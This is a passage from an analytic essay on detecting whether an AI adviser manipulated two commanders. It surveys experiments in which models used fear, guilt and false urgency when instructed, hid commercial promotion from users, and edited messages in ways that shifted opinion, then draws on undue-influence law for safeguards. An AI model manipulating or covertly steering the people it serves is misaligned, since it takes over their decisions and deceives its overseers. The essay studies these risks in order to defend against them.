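The test can pass harmful influence and fail harmless influence. Nagging survives disclosure because the victim already knows about it. If the servant opens a tense meeting with a harmless joke to relax Ben, explaining the joke would spoil it. The judge should therefore apply the test only to whatever changed Ben's view of the budget, and should check for pressure separately.

A thoroughly changed Ben may also approve of the influence, so it would be better to describe the servant's methods to people who hold the views Ben recorded before the dispute and ask whether the same conversations would still move them. Someone other than the servant should write that description from the transcripts.

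### Counting manipulative tactics

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation, which they defined as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens reason. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They measured separately how often a model attempts manipulation and whether people change their minds.

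Each participant gave an opinion about a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. One version of the instruction also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, while the other told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave an opinion again and could act on it, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The funds, the supplements and the petitions' sponsors were fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

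To measure attempts, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging some other group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it was not. So it sometimes used them merely because it had a goal.

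However, using manipulative techniques more often did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions. On investments, the version with the manipulative instructions was better at strengthening opinions that already leaned its way, but no better at reversing opinions or getting people to stake money. On health, it reversed more opinions than the other version did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. People were less likely to move the model's way in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These last results are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of comparisons.

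A judge therefore can't conclude from twenty guilt trips in the transcripts that they changed Ben's mind, or from a 60-unit move that the servant manipulated him. Failed attempts are still worth counting, because they show what the servant was willing to do. A low count is less reassuring, because a superintelligent servant could move Ben wherever it liked without using any of the eight tactics. None of them covers careful timing or a one-sided choice of true facts, and in this study the cards and both versions of the model were one-sided by design.

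The results also varied by country. Nearly all comparisons between India and the other two countries showed significant differences, so Ben may not respond as the average participant did.

### True arguments in overwhelming quantity

Suppose the servant gives Ben more good arguments than he can answer. It hides nothing, appeals to his reason, tells him only the truth and never presses him. This isn't clearly wrong on any of the four accounts, but it could still decide the dispute.

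Some of the best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, an AI model or a human tried to change someone's mind about a British policy, typically for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They also included 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

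The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In another experiment, the AI raised more money for charity than canvassers from the same firm, although participants were giving away parts of a £1 bonus.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

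The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

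Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people, but they can't tell from their data which is right. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In either case, Ben could be responding sensibly to what he hears. The third possibility is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, which would be a mistake if the persuader could find as many for the other side. Suppose there are 400 true facts in favour of a large settlement budget and 600 in favour of a small one. A servant that gives Ben 37 of the 400 and none of the 600 tells him nothing false, but he may still misjudge which side the evidence favours.

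The disclosure test helps a little. The servant or an auditor could tell Ben that the servant had 600 facts on the other side and gave him none. The judge could also ask Ben which few claims he is relying on, then have someone else present only those to him slowly, with the best replies. If they still convince him, the number of claims did no harm. About 70% of the AI's effect remained at human speed, so fast AI may achieve much of its effect without overwhelming people.

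### Whether laboratory persuasion carries over

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, accepts the experimental results but considers the settings contrived. Judging mainly by how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved in the world, Linch places the persuasiveness of current systems between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional, with moderate uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. It suggests this may be because reaching people is expensive, mistakes have more serious consequences in real life, and people hear competing views.

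What people say can also differ from what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI. In the second of their two experiments, the conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best approaches for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition, so a firm opponent like Ben may be harder to move to action than the average suggests. The judge also shouldn't assume that Ben's signature measures his conviction.

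These replies are much weaker when commanders consult the servant every day. It easily reaches Ada and Ben, who bring it questions and pay attention to the answers. They may hear few competing views if it is their main adviser. The seriousness of a mistake gives them some protection, since Ben has far more reason to think hard about a national or planetary budget than a paid participant has about a survey question.

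The effects of persuasion can fade, but this would not protect the commanders, because the servant needs Ben's agreement only on the day he signs and can talk to him that morning. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned participants again, in most cases about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

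It can also talk to him every morning. If the fading is steady, those figures mean that an effect halves about every three and a half months. If effects also add up, and each day's conversation moves Ben by only a tenth of a point, he would eventually settle about 16 points from where he would otherwise have been, which is more than a single conversation achieved at its strongest. Steady fading and simple addition are both crude assumptions. People may get tired of an argument or come to resist it, and the researchers say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Klenk also worries that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may lose some of their capacity for independent judgment. If so, Ben's resistance could weaken over the same period.

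### Whether the servant could have produced the opposite result

The 37 facts suggest a further test, which is whether the servant could as easily have moved Ada to Ben's view. If it could, its choice of whom to move decided the outcome, rather than the reasons it gave. A judge can apply this two-direction test without finding a bad tactic. The correction about the ships passes, because an honest servant could not have used the flight records to convince Ben that half the ships fail. A servant that could have persuaded either commander in a few months fails the test, even if every argument it used was respectable.

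To make the test more exact, let *u* be the average amount people move towards a claim when a persuader argues for it, and *d* the average amount they move away from it when the same persuader argues against it.

Effect of the persuader's side = (*u* + *d*) / 2

Shared pull = (*u* − *d*) / 2

The shared pull is whatever moves people in the same direction no matter which side the persuader takes. It should include the effect of good reasons. If the shared pull is near zero and the persuader's side has a large effect, the persuader's choice of side determined where people ended up.

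Experiments by Costello and colleagues give figures for both measures. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly chose whether a model would argue for or against it. The table gives the average changes in belief in three of the experiments and the two measures calculated from them. Here *u* is the fall in belief when the model argued against the theory, so a positive shared pull is a pull towards rejecting it.

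| Model | Fall when it argued against the theory | Rise when it argued for it | Effect of the side | Shared pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | 12.9 | −0.8 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 11.0 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about equally far toward a theory or away from it, although a fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. Participants gave no sign of noticing which model was misleading them. They rated the model that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and about as unbiased. Although the average shifts were similar, large shifts in the first experiment were more often toward the truth. Of those who heard the case against the theory, 16% moved by at least 40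 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Telling the model to use accurate claims cut its ability to promote the false theories by about two-thirds but barely reduced its ability to debunk them. Even then, the side it argued mattered more than twice as much as the pull common to both sides. A few false claims still got through, but most of what it told people in favour of false theories was accurate, so a servant that never lies could still mislead its commanders.

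These results also show where the test fails. Someone who had honestly debunked a false theory would not pass if the judge compared them with a model that was free to lie, even though they were right. The judge should hold both persuaders to the same standard of accuracy and look for persuasive force that they share, while accepting that the side they argue may still make a difference. A doctor who talks a patient into taking a necessary drug could perhaps have used carefully chosen truths to talk the patient out of it. The doctor's advice is still sound, because the evidence determined which side the doctor took. Failing the test shows that the outcome depended on the servant's choice of side, and the judge then has to ask what determined that choice.

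Failure is harder to interpret when the dispute is about values. There may be good arguments for both 20 and 80, and thoughtful people might move either way after hearing them. In that case, failure doesn't show that the servant used a bad argument. But the servant still settled a question that was Ada and Ben's to decide, when it could have given both of them the arguments for each side.

Passing can also mislead, because the servant may have been able to move only the lonelier or more trusting commander, whatever the merits of 80. To check, the judge would need a persuader to argue for both larger and smaller budgets with people like Ada and people like Ben. If the reasons favour a large budget, both groups should move up more readily than down. If only those like Ben can be moved, and they move as readily down as up, the servant has probably picked the commander who was easier to persuade.

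Such stand-ins would give only a rough answer because, unlike the commanders, they haven't spent a year being studied by the servant. Costello and colleagues also chose people who were unsure, and committed commanders may be harder to persuade in either direction. The servant shouldn't do the persuading if it knows what the test is for, because it could argue badly for the side it didn't choose and make its choice look like the only one the evidence supported. A separate system would be safer if nobody tells it which side the commanders came to favor. It would also need to be nearly as persuasive as the servant, because otherwise its failure to change people's minds would be weak evidence about what the servant could have done.

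## What experiments with AI mediators show about noticing steering

Asking Ada and Ben whether the servant steered them would be much simpler than running the tests described so far, but their answers would help only if people can tell when an AI has shaped their agreement. Several experiments bear on this, although most were designed to test whether AI mediators are useful.

### The Habermas Machine

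The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. Given a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, it tries to write a statement that the whole group will endorse:

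1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The participants rank these themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
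6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The participants never talk to each other. Each deals with the machine privately, as Ada and Ben might with their servant, but they all see the leading statements and know that an algorithm wrote them.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member, chosen at random, acted as mediator. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and the human mediators' 44% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

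The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. Across the main experiments, with 1,692 people, this gap grew by about 8 percentage points on average. When one person in a group of five switches to the majority side, the gap grows by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In one sample, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

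Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement didn't change, so hearing other views doesn't by itself explain the effect. The chatbots in DeliberationBench, which weren't instructed to seek agreement, didn't bring people closer together either.

In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and the machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, this weight rose to 0.36. By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. But the participants moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20–26%, so a judge who read only the final statements might think that the minority had gained support.

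### What its convergence shows about genuine agreement

The developers trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, not to change anyone's mind, but opinions moved anyway. Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards what the rest of their group had originally thought. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a good statement of common ground helped people to shift. This is only a correlation, so people may have endorsed the statement because they had already shifted.

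Participants' reports are hard to interpret. In 60.3% of discussions, they said their view hadn't changed. In 66.6%, they said the group's statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written at the start. Both answers can be true, because a well-written statement may express a person's old view better than they did. But if Ben says the servant's draft puts his view perfectly, a judge can't tell whether the draft captured his view or changed it.

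Tessler and colleagues tested for bias and found no significant link between the side that the machine's statements favoured and the direction in which groups moved. They also recruited 200 people, representative of the British population, to discuss the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. They argue that the deliberation caused these shifts, not a slant in the AI. That may be right, but their test measures which side a statement took and could miss a slant in what the statement emphasised.

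A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), makes a more modest claim about what the machine finds. It defines common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a discussion without necessarily believing it deeply. By this definition, Ben could endorse a statement that the settlement budget should grow while still privately wanting 20 units. His endorsement would show that he was willing to proceed, not that he had come to agree with Ada.

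The 2026 paper also reports that the simulated election contributed most to winning endorsement, so much of the machine's success came from predicting what each person would approve. A manipulative servant would need the same skill. Tessler and colleagues worry mainly about mistaken predictions, which could disadvantage people who express themselves in unusual ways. They suggest letting participants see and correct the rankings the machine predicts for them. They say that an AI should never "manipulate participants into agreement", and that friendly one-to-one coaching carries a higher risk of this.

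In surveys from the original experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is mildly reassuring about the Habermas Machine, which let people criticise and vote on everything it proposed. It would be much less reassuring about the servant, because a manipulated Ben wouldn't report pressure either. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which reviews criticism of the machine, concludes that endorsement alone is not enough and that people also need to be able to trace and contest how a system represented what they said.

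### Steering that left agreement unchanged

A mediator can also change what a group decides without making its members agree more. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in an experiment where 879 people, in groups of three, divided $7,200 among nine charities. There were three rounds, with three charities in each. In each round, members privately proposed a split, chatted for up to five minutes, and then privately proposed a split again. Groups whose final proposals were closer together had more influence over the real donation, so they had a reason to agree.

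In the first study, 204 people worked with three AI facilitators in turn: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instructions. In the second study, 675 people had one round with no facilitator and two with Gemini, which used a different strategy each time. One strategy was to summarise the discussion, and the other was to watch for common problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and step in when one appeared. For both strategies, Gemini had instructions to stay neutral and not introduce its own ideas.

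Neither strategy raised consensus significantly more than having no facilitator. On a scale that ran up to 100, consensus rose by an average of 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the problem-spotter. More than half the groups without a facilitator finished at 100, which left little room for improvement.

Donations still shifted. Groups with the problem-spotter gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups with no facilitator, and groups with the summariser gave 3.8 points less. In the first study, groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than unaided groups did.

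Parisi and colleagues think this happened mainly because the facilitators repeated participants' proposals, which made unusual ones seem more important. In one discussion, a participant proposed giving 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another preferred to give everything to the animal charities but was happy to change. Gemini repeated both splits, and the first participant said the second would be fine too. Gemini then asked whether the group would be comfortable giving the orphans nothing. It hardly pushed for this, since it also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for them, but by then the more extreme split had become the formal proposal.

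The researchers designed the study to measure consensus, and they describe the analysis of steering as exploratory. With nine charities and two strategies, there were at least 18 chances to find a difference. The result for the Global Fund for Women remains significant after a simple correction for that number (p < 0.001), but the size of the shift is less certain. A new experiment that named the charity in advance would be more convincing.

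Participants generally preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive (90 comments about the summariser and 106 about the problem-spotter). But members' shares of the conversation did not become more equal, and people sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

They also report that participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators steered them. Their questionnaires didn't ask about trust, so the support for this is weaker than it sounds. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with and without a facilitator, and the average for feeling heard was 4.4 with one and 4.5 without. The study does show that people preferred the facilitators even though the facilitators had shifted some of their decisions.

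The questionnaires didn't ask whether the facilitator had favoured a charity either, so we can't be sure that nobody noticed. The complaints were mostly about interruptions and long messages. Participants would have found the steering very hard to notice, because each group saw only its own discussions, and one group giving a charity a little less isn't odd. The pattern appeared only when the researchers compared many groups.

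Other studies of groups also suggest that a pleasant discussion is little guide to the decision. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 24 groups in Korea each had three senior members and one junior. An AI that posted counterarguments to the majority's view improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied, but 80% of decisions across the experiment still followed the seniors' preferences. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups did a task in which each member held different facts. An AI facilitator got people to share more of them, but had no significant effect on the final decision. Facilitators evidently don't always change outcomes, and asking whether the discussion went well wouldn't have shown which ones did.

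Newer work still relies heavily on such measures. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) developed a facilitator that learns its own rules from earlier conversations and tested it in 462 discussions. Participants felt safer and better heard than with facilitators that followed rules written by people. In one task, groups had to agree on a charity, and success meant a unanimous choice. A facilitator that always led groups to the same charity could have had a perfect score.

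### How often people notice deliberate steering

The clearest evidence on whether people notice steering comes from shopping, where people dealt with an AI one-on-one. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, on the understanding that they would receive it. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to promote, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a promoted book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

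Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of the books they named that were promoted. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

| How the system promoted the books | Chose a promoted book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
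| AI showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI tried to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Showing the promoted books first had little effect, but persuasion nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them. Only 22.3% of the people the AI tried to persuade reported any bias, and this fell to 14.6% when it also tried to hide its aim. Those who noticed something could usually say which book the AI was promoting, so the difficulty was becoming suspicious at all. The warning and labels helped people identify promoted books but did not significantly reduce the number who chose one.

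Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Those the AI had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points. A dollar isn't much, and a promoted book could still be good, so keeping it wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if Ben still wants 80 units after learning what the servant did, a judge shouldn't take that as proof that the servant did nothing wrong.

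In the transcripts, the AI was most likely to succeed when it raised doubts about the other books or described them flatly. The models chose their own tactics, so these are only correlations. But they suggest that someone reading the servant's conversations with Ben should check how it described the budgets it didn't recommend, as well as how it praised the one it did.

### Editing what commanders tell each other

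If Ada and Ben communicate through the servant, it can also steer them by rewording their messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts while keeping their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism. They did this even in posts that stayed on the same side of the issue, where the writers would have had less reason to object.

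The researchers then used a mathematical model to work out what happens when people keep responding to each other's edited opinions. Each person repeatedly updates their view as follows, where λ (lambda) is the weight they give to their original opinion:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × what the others seem to think

In the simplest version, the AI moves every opinion a fraction *k* of the way towards a point of its own. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of editing everyone's original opinion once, multiplied by

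(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)*k*).

This formula also works for two people who listen only to each other. Suppose the servant moves every message a tenth of the way towards a budget of 80, so that a message meaning 50 arrives as 53. Ada and Ben each give 10% weight to their original view and 90% to what the other seems to think. Ada ends up at about 66 and Ben at about 63, instead of the 52 and 48 they would reach without the editing. Editing their original opinions once would raise their average by only 3, but editing every message raises it by about 14.

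Either way, Ada and Ben finish about 3 units apart. A judge who measured only how closely they agreed would see no difference, as happened in the charity experiment. In this example they are unusually open to each other. If they gave 30% weight to their original views, the shift would be about 6 units.

When Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the final shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial one. Because the opinions were simulated, the result can't show whether real people would notice or resist the editing.

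Asking an AI for its own opinion wouldn't reliably reveal which way it edits, because its stated opinions and its edits were only moderately related, and on atheism they pointed in opposite directions. Removing an AI's instructions one at a time was more direct and worked better in a test of Grok, the AI model that explains posts on the social network X. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights, and the researchers traced most of this imbalance to an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives.

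### A mediator that looked for trades

Mediation can also produce agreements that are better by the standards people had at the start. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played a seller in a bitter dispute over a basketball jersey. GPT-4o always played the buyer, who wanted a refund, and both sides had posted negative reviews of each other. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator, or no mediator.

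Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each mattered. The buyer's points were fixed, with 57 on getting a refund and 14 on keeping its review online. Suppose a seller put 60 points on getting that review removed and 20 on refusing the refund. If the seller refuses the refund and the review stays, the buyer gets 14 points from these two issues and the seller gets 20. If the seller gives a full refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 and the seller gets 60. Both gain from this trade without changing what they want.

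The AI mediators suggested trades at 38% of their opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides' priorities differed enough to make trades worthwhile, disputes with an AI mediator tended to produce more total points than those with a human one, though the result was only marginal (p = 0.056). A dispute with no deal counted as zero, so the total reflects both how good the deals were and how often people reached one.

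Disputes ended without a deal in 47% of cases with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human mediator, but these differences were not significant. The possible gain in value was therefore barely visible in the agreement rate, just as the steering in the charity experiment was not visible in the consensus score. The AI mediators also made sellers' messages less angry. That could help people see a good trade, but a servant could use the same effect to wear down a reasonable objection.

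### Which signals are worth trusting

Satisfaction, trust, feeling included and reaching agreement are all poor evidence that an agreement is genuine, because a successful manipulator would produce them too.

A better approach is to compare results with and without the mediator. For Ada and Ben, this could mean giving the same dispute to stand-ins, some with the servant's help and some without, or comparing many of the commanders' past settlements. Small shifts take a lot of data to detect. If comparable settlements have a standard deviation of 20 units, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5.5 units would require about 200 settlements with the servant and 200 without it. A shift of 30 units would require fewer than ten of each.

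A shift in the outcome doesn't prove manipulation, since a mediator that finds a new option also changes the result. The priorities that people recorded beforehand help distinguish the two. If both commanders gain by their own earlier priorities, the servant has probably found a real improvement. If one of them loses, the judge should find out why, since an honest correction or open persuasion can look the same as manipulation.

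The judge should check each commander's score separately. Measured by their original wishes, Ada and Ben's combined score is the same under an even split as under a budget of 80, so the total alone would not show what Ben had lost.

Recorded priorities have weaknesses too. Hale and Gratch asked sellers to state their priorities again after the dispute, and the two sets of answers were only moderately correlated (0.58), so small gains may mean little. Their mediators could also see both sides' priorities, which presumably helped them suggest trades. If Ada and Ben want their servant to suggest trades, they will have to tell it roughly what matters to them, but they can still withhold their notes on what would change their minds.

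Steering could be easier or harder for the commanders to notice than it was for the people in these experiments. The groups were mostly strangers who talked for minutes about matters that would barely affect them. Ada and Ben have more at stake, but the servant's influence on them could build up over years, too gradually for either to notice.

The AI systems in these experiments are also well behind the best available today, and even further behind a superintelligence. When the shopping models tried to hide their aim, they were about a third less successful at getting people to choose promoted books. A more capable system might be able to hide its influence without losing any of it.

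## Protecting the commanders: independent advice, joint sessions and delay

If Ada and Ben can't rely on noticing their servant's influence, they can agree beforehand on procedures that limit it or make it easier to undo. Judges and mediators have long dealt with people who consented to something after a trusted or better-informed party influenced them, and some of their rules would suit the commanders.

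### The law of undue influence

English courts can cancel a gift or contract if someone obtained it by misusing influence over another person. *Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) describes the best-known case. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood and accepted its vow of poverty and rule of obedience. In the 1870s she gave the Mother Superior large sums of money and railway stock that she had inherited. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to get the gifts back.

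The Court of Appeal found that the Superior had not pressed Miss Allcard for the money or kept it for personal gain. But members could not seek outside advice without the Superior's consent. The court presumed from the religious relationship that the gifts resulted from the Superior's influence, and the Superior could not prove otherwise. Miss Allcard still recovered nothing, because she had waited six years after leaving to sue.

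The leading modern judgment on undue influence is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls repeated a phrase from 1807, that a court must ask "how the intention was produced". The burden of proof normally shifts to the other party if the person complaining trusted that party with her financial affairs and the transaction calls for an explanation. Lord Nicholls observed that without the second condition, the law would have to presume that a child's Christmas present to a parent was the result of undue influence. Once the burden shifts, the other party must produce evidence that her consent was free, and the worse the deal was for her, the stronger that evidence has to be.

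In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law assumes that one side has influence over the other, so nobody has to prove that there was trust. Ben's relationship with a superintelligent servant that has advised him for years would seem to belong on that list.

### Making the agreement explain itself

Ben's move from 20 units to 80 needs an explanation if every reason he recorded still stands. Under a rule like the English one, the order would not take effect until someone showed how he had freely changed his mind. The judge wouldn't have to prove that the servant manipulated him. Manipulation leaves little evidence, and this rule stops the servant from benefiting from that. The rule also places little burden on honest corrections. If Ben moves to 60 after seeing the flight records, the explanation is short and other people can check it.

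However, courts wait for somebody to complain. Miss Allcard complained after she had left the sisterhood, and the wives when they were in danger of losing their homes, but a manipulated Ben is content. The commanders therefore need a safeguard that applies even if he never complains, and the rules for banks provide a model. A bank usually doesn't know how a husband got his wife's signature, but it benefits from the signature, as Ada benefits from Ben's change of mind. The House of Lords held that a bank must take protective steps whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if nothing looks wrong.

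The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) applied this to a couple's joint loan of £384,000, of which £39,500 was to pay off one partner's debts. The Court of Appeal had looked at the loan as a whole and decided the bank had no reason to take those steps. The Supreme Court preferred a fixed rule because lenders are badly placed to judge the risk case by case. Under that rule, the bank must take the steps if more than a trivial amount of the loan is to pay off one partner's debts.

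Ada and Ben could also adopt a fixed rule, such as requiring an explanation for any agreement that leaves either of them worse off than an even split, judged by the scores they recorded before the dispute. A budget of 80 would trigger this rule. The budget of 70 that Ben accepted after the servant corrected his error would trigger it too, but he could explain that in an afternoon. The rule would not detect any influence that had already affected the recorded scores.

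It would also catch some innocent changes. Allen worries that courts ask whether "ordinary motives" can explain a gift, even though a religious motive may explain it perfectly well. Ben might come to love space for reasons the judge finds odd, and he would then have to defend his sincere conversion before a sceptical judge.

A more serious weakness is that the rule works best against people who can't produce good evidence. The House of Lords recalled a case in which a father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their inheritance for his debts, and lost after failing to appear in court. A superintelligent servant would give a convincing explanation of its conduct, so the commanders should accept only explanations that people can check without its help.

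### What independent advice can establish

In undue influence cases, the usual way to show that someone consented freely is to show that they had independent advice. The House of Lords said that a solicitor advising a wife in this position should meet her face to face without her husband, explain in plain language what she is signing and what she could lose, and make clear that the decision is hers alone. The bank must supply the financial facts that the solicitor needs. The solicitor normally has no veto, because an adult may make an unwise decision for her own reasons.

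An adviser could do much the same for Ben. The adviser would go through his recorded reasons with him, show him how much he valued a budget of 80 when he wrote them, and remind him that he can refuse. This should catch misunderstandings and missing facts. It may also help if Ben has resigned himself to 80 because he thinks Ada will never sign anything else.

But Lord Nicholls warned that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence. A manipulated Ben might listen to his adviser and sign anyway. Allen reports that lawyers disagree about whether advice can show that consent was free when the person heard it and ignored it. One view is that it still can, and another is that it almost never can. The second view seems safer for Ben when his recorded reasons can't explain his choice.

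The servant may also have influenced Ben's view of advisers before he met one. The judge who first heard Miss Allcard's case suggested that a believer might see outside legal advice as an evil temptation. The servant could create a milder distrust by remarking now and then that outsiders don't understand spaceflight. The adviser should therefore ask Ben what the servant has told him about advisers.

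Advice can also become a formality. The wives' lawyers argued that solicitors' advice was often so perfunctory that the system was a charade, and Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. But he refused to make solicitors confirm that a wife was free of undue influence, because the questioning would be intrusive, inconclusive and expensive. To save money, he also let the same solicitor advise both spouses if there was no conflict of interest. These savings make sense for an ordinary mortgage, but Ada and Ben are dividing a far larger sum and can pay for separate advisers and some intrusive questioning.

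### Mediators who apply pressure

*The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, an American professional code, makes party self-determination its first standard and defines it as "a voluntary, uncoerced decision" based on free and informed choices about the process and the outcome. It tells mediators not to undermine self-determination for the sake of a higher settlement rate. A servant would have the same motive to do so if its builders judged it by how often its commanders agreed. The code also acknowledges that a mediator can't personally ensure that each party's choice is free and informed.

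Diplomats are often less scrupulous. In *International Mediation*, Zartman and Touval (1985) describe three roles that a mediator can play. A communicator carries messages between parties who can't talk directly, and a formulator suggests solutions that they haven't thought of. A manipulator uses power to move them towards agreement, for instance by offering aid, withholding it or threatening to side with the opponent. Zartman and Touval write that "stalemate is necessary to mediation", and a manipulator may strengthen the weaker party for a time so that neither can win and both still need help.

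Manipulative mediators can be defended on the grounds that the disputes they settle can be deadly. Zartman and Touval studied the Soviet mediation after the 1965 war between India and Pakistan, which led both sides to withdraw their forces. They also studied the British and American effort that brought majority rule to Zimbabwe, during which Henry Kissinger offered economic aid to the white settlers. Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) examined international crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that manipulation was more effective than gentler styles at producing formal agreements and ending crises. They found that facilitation, in which the mediator mainly helps the parties communicate, was the most effective at producing a lasting reduction in tension.

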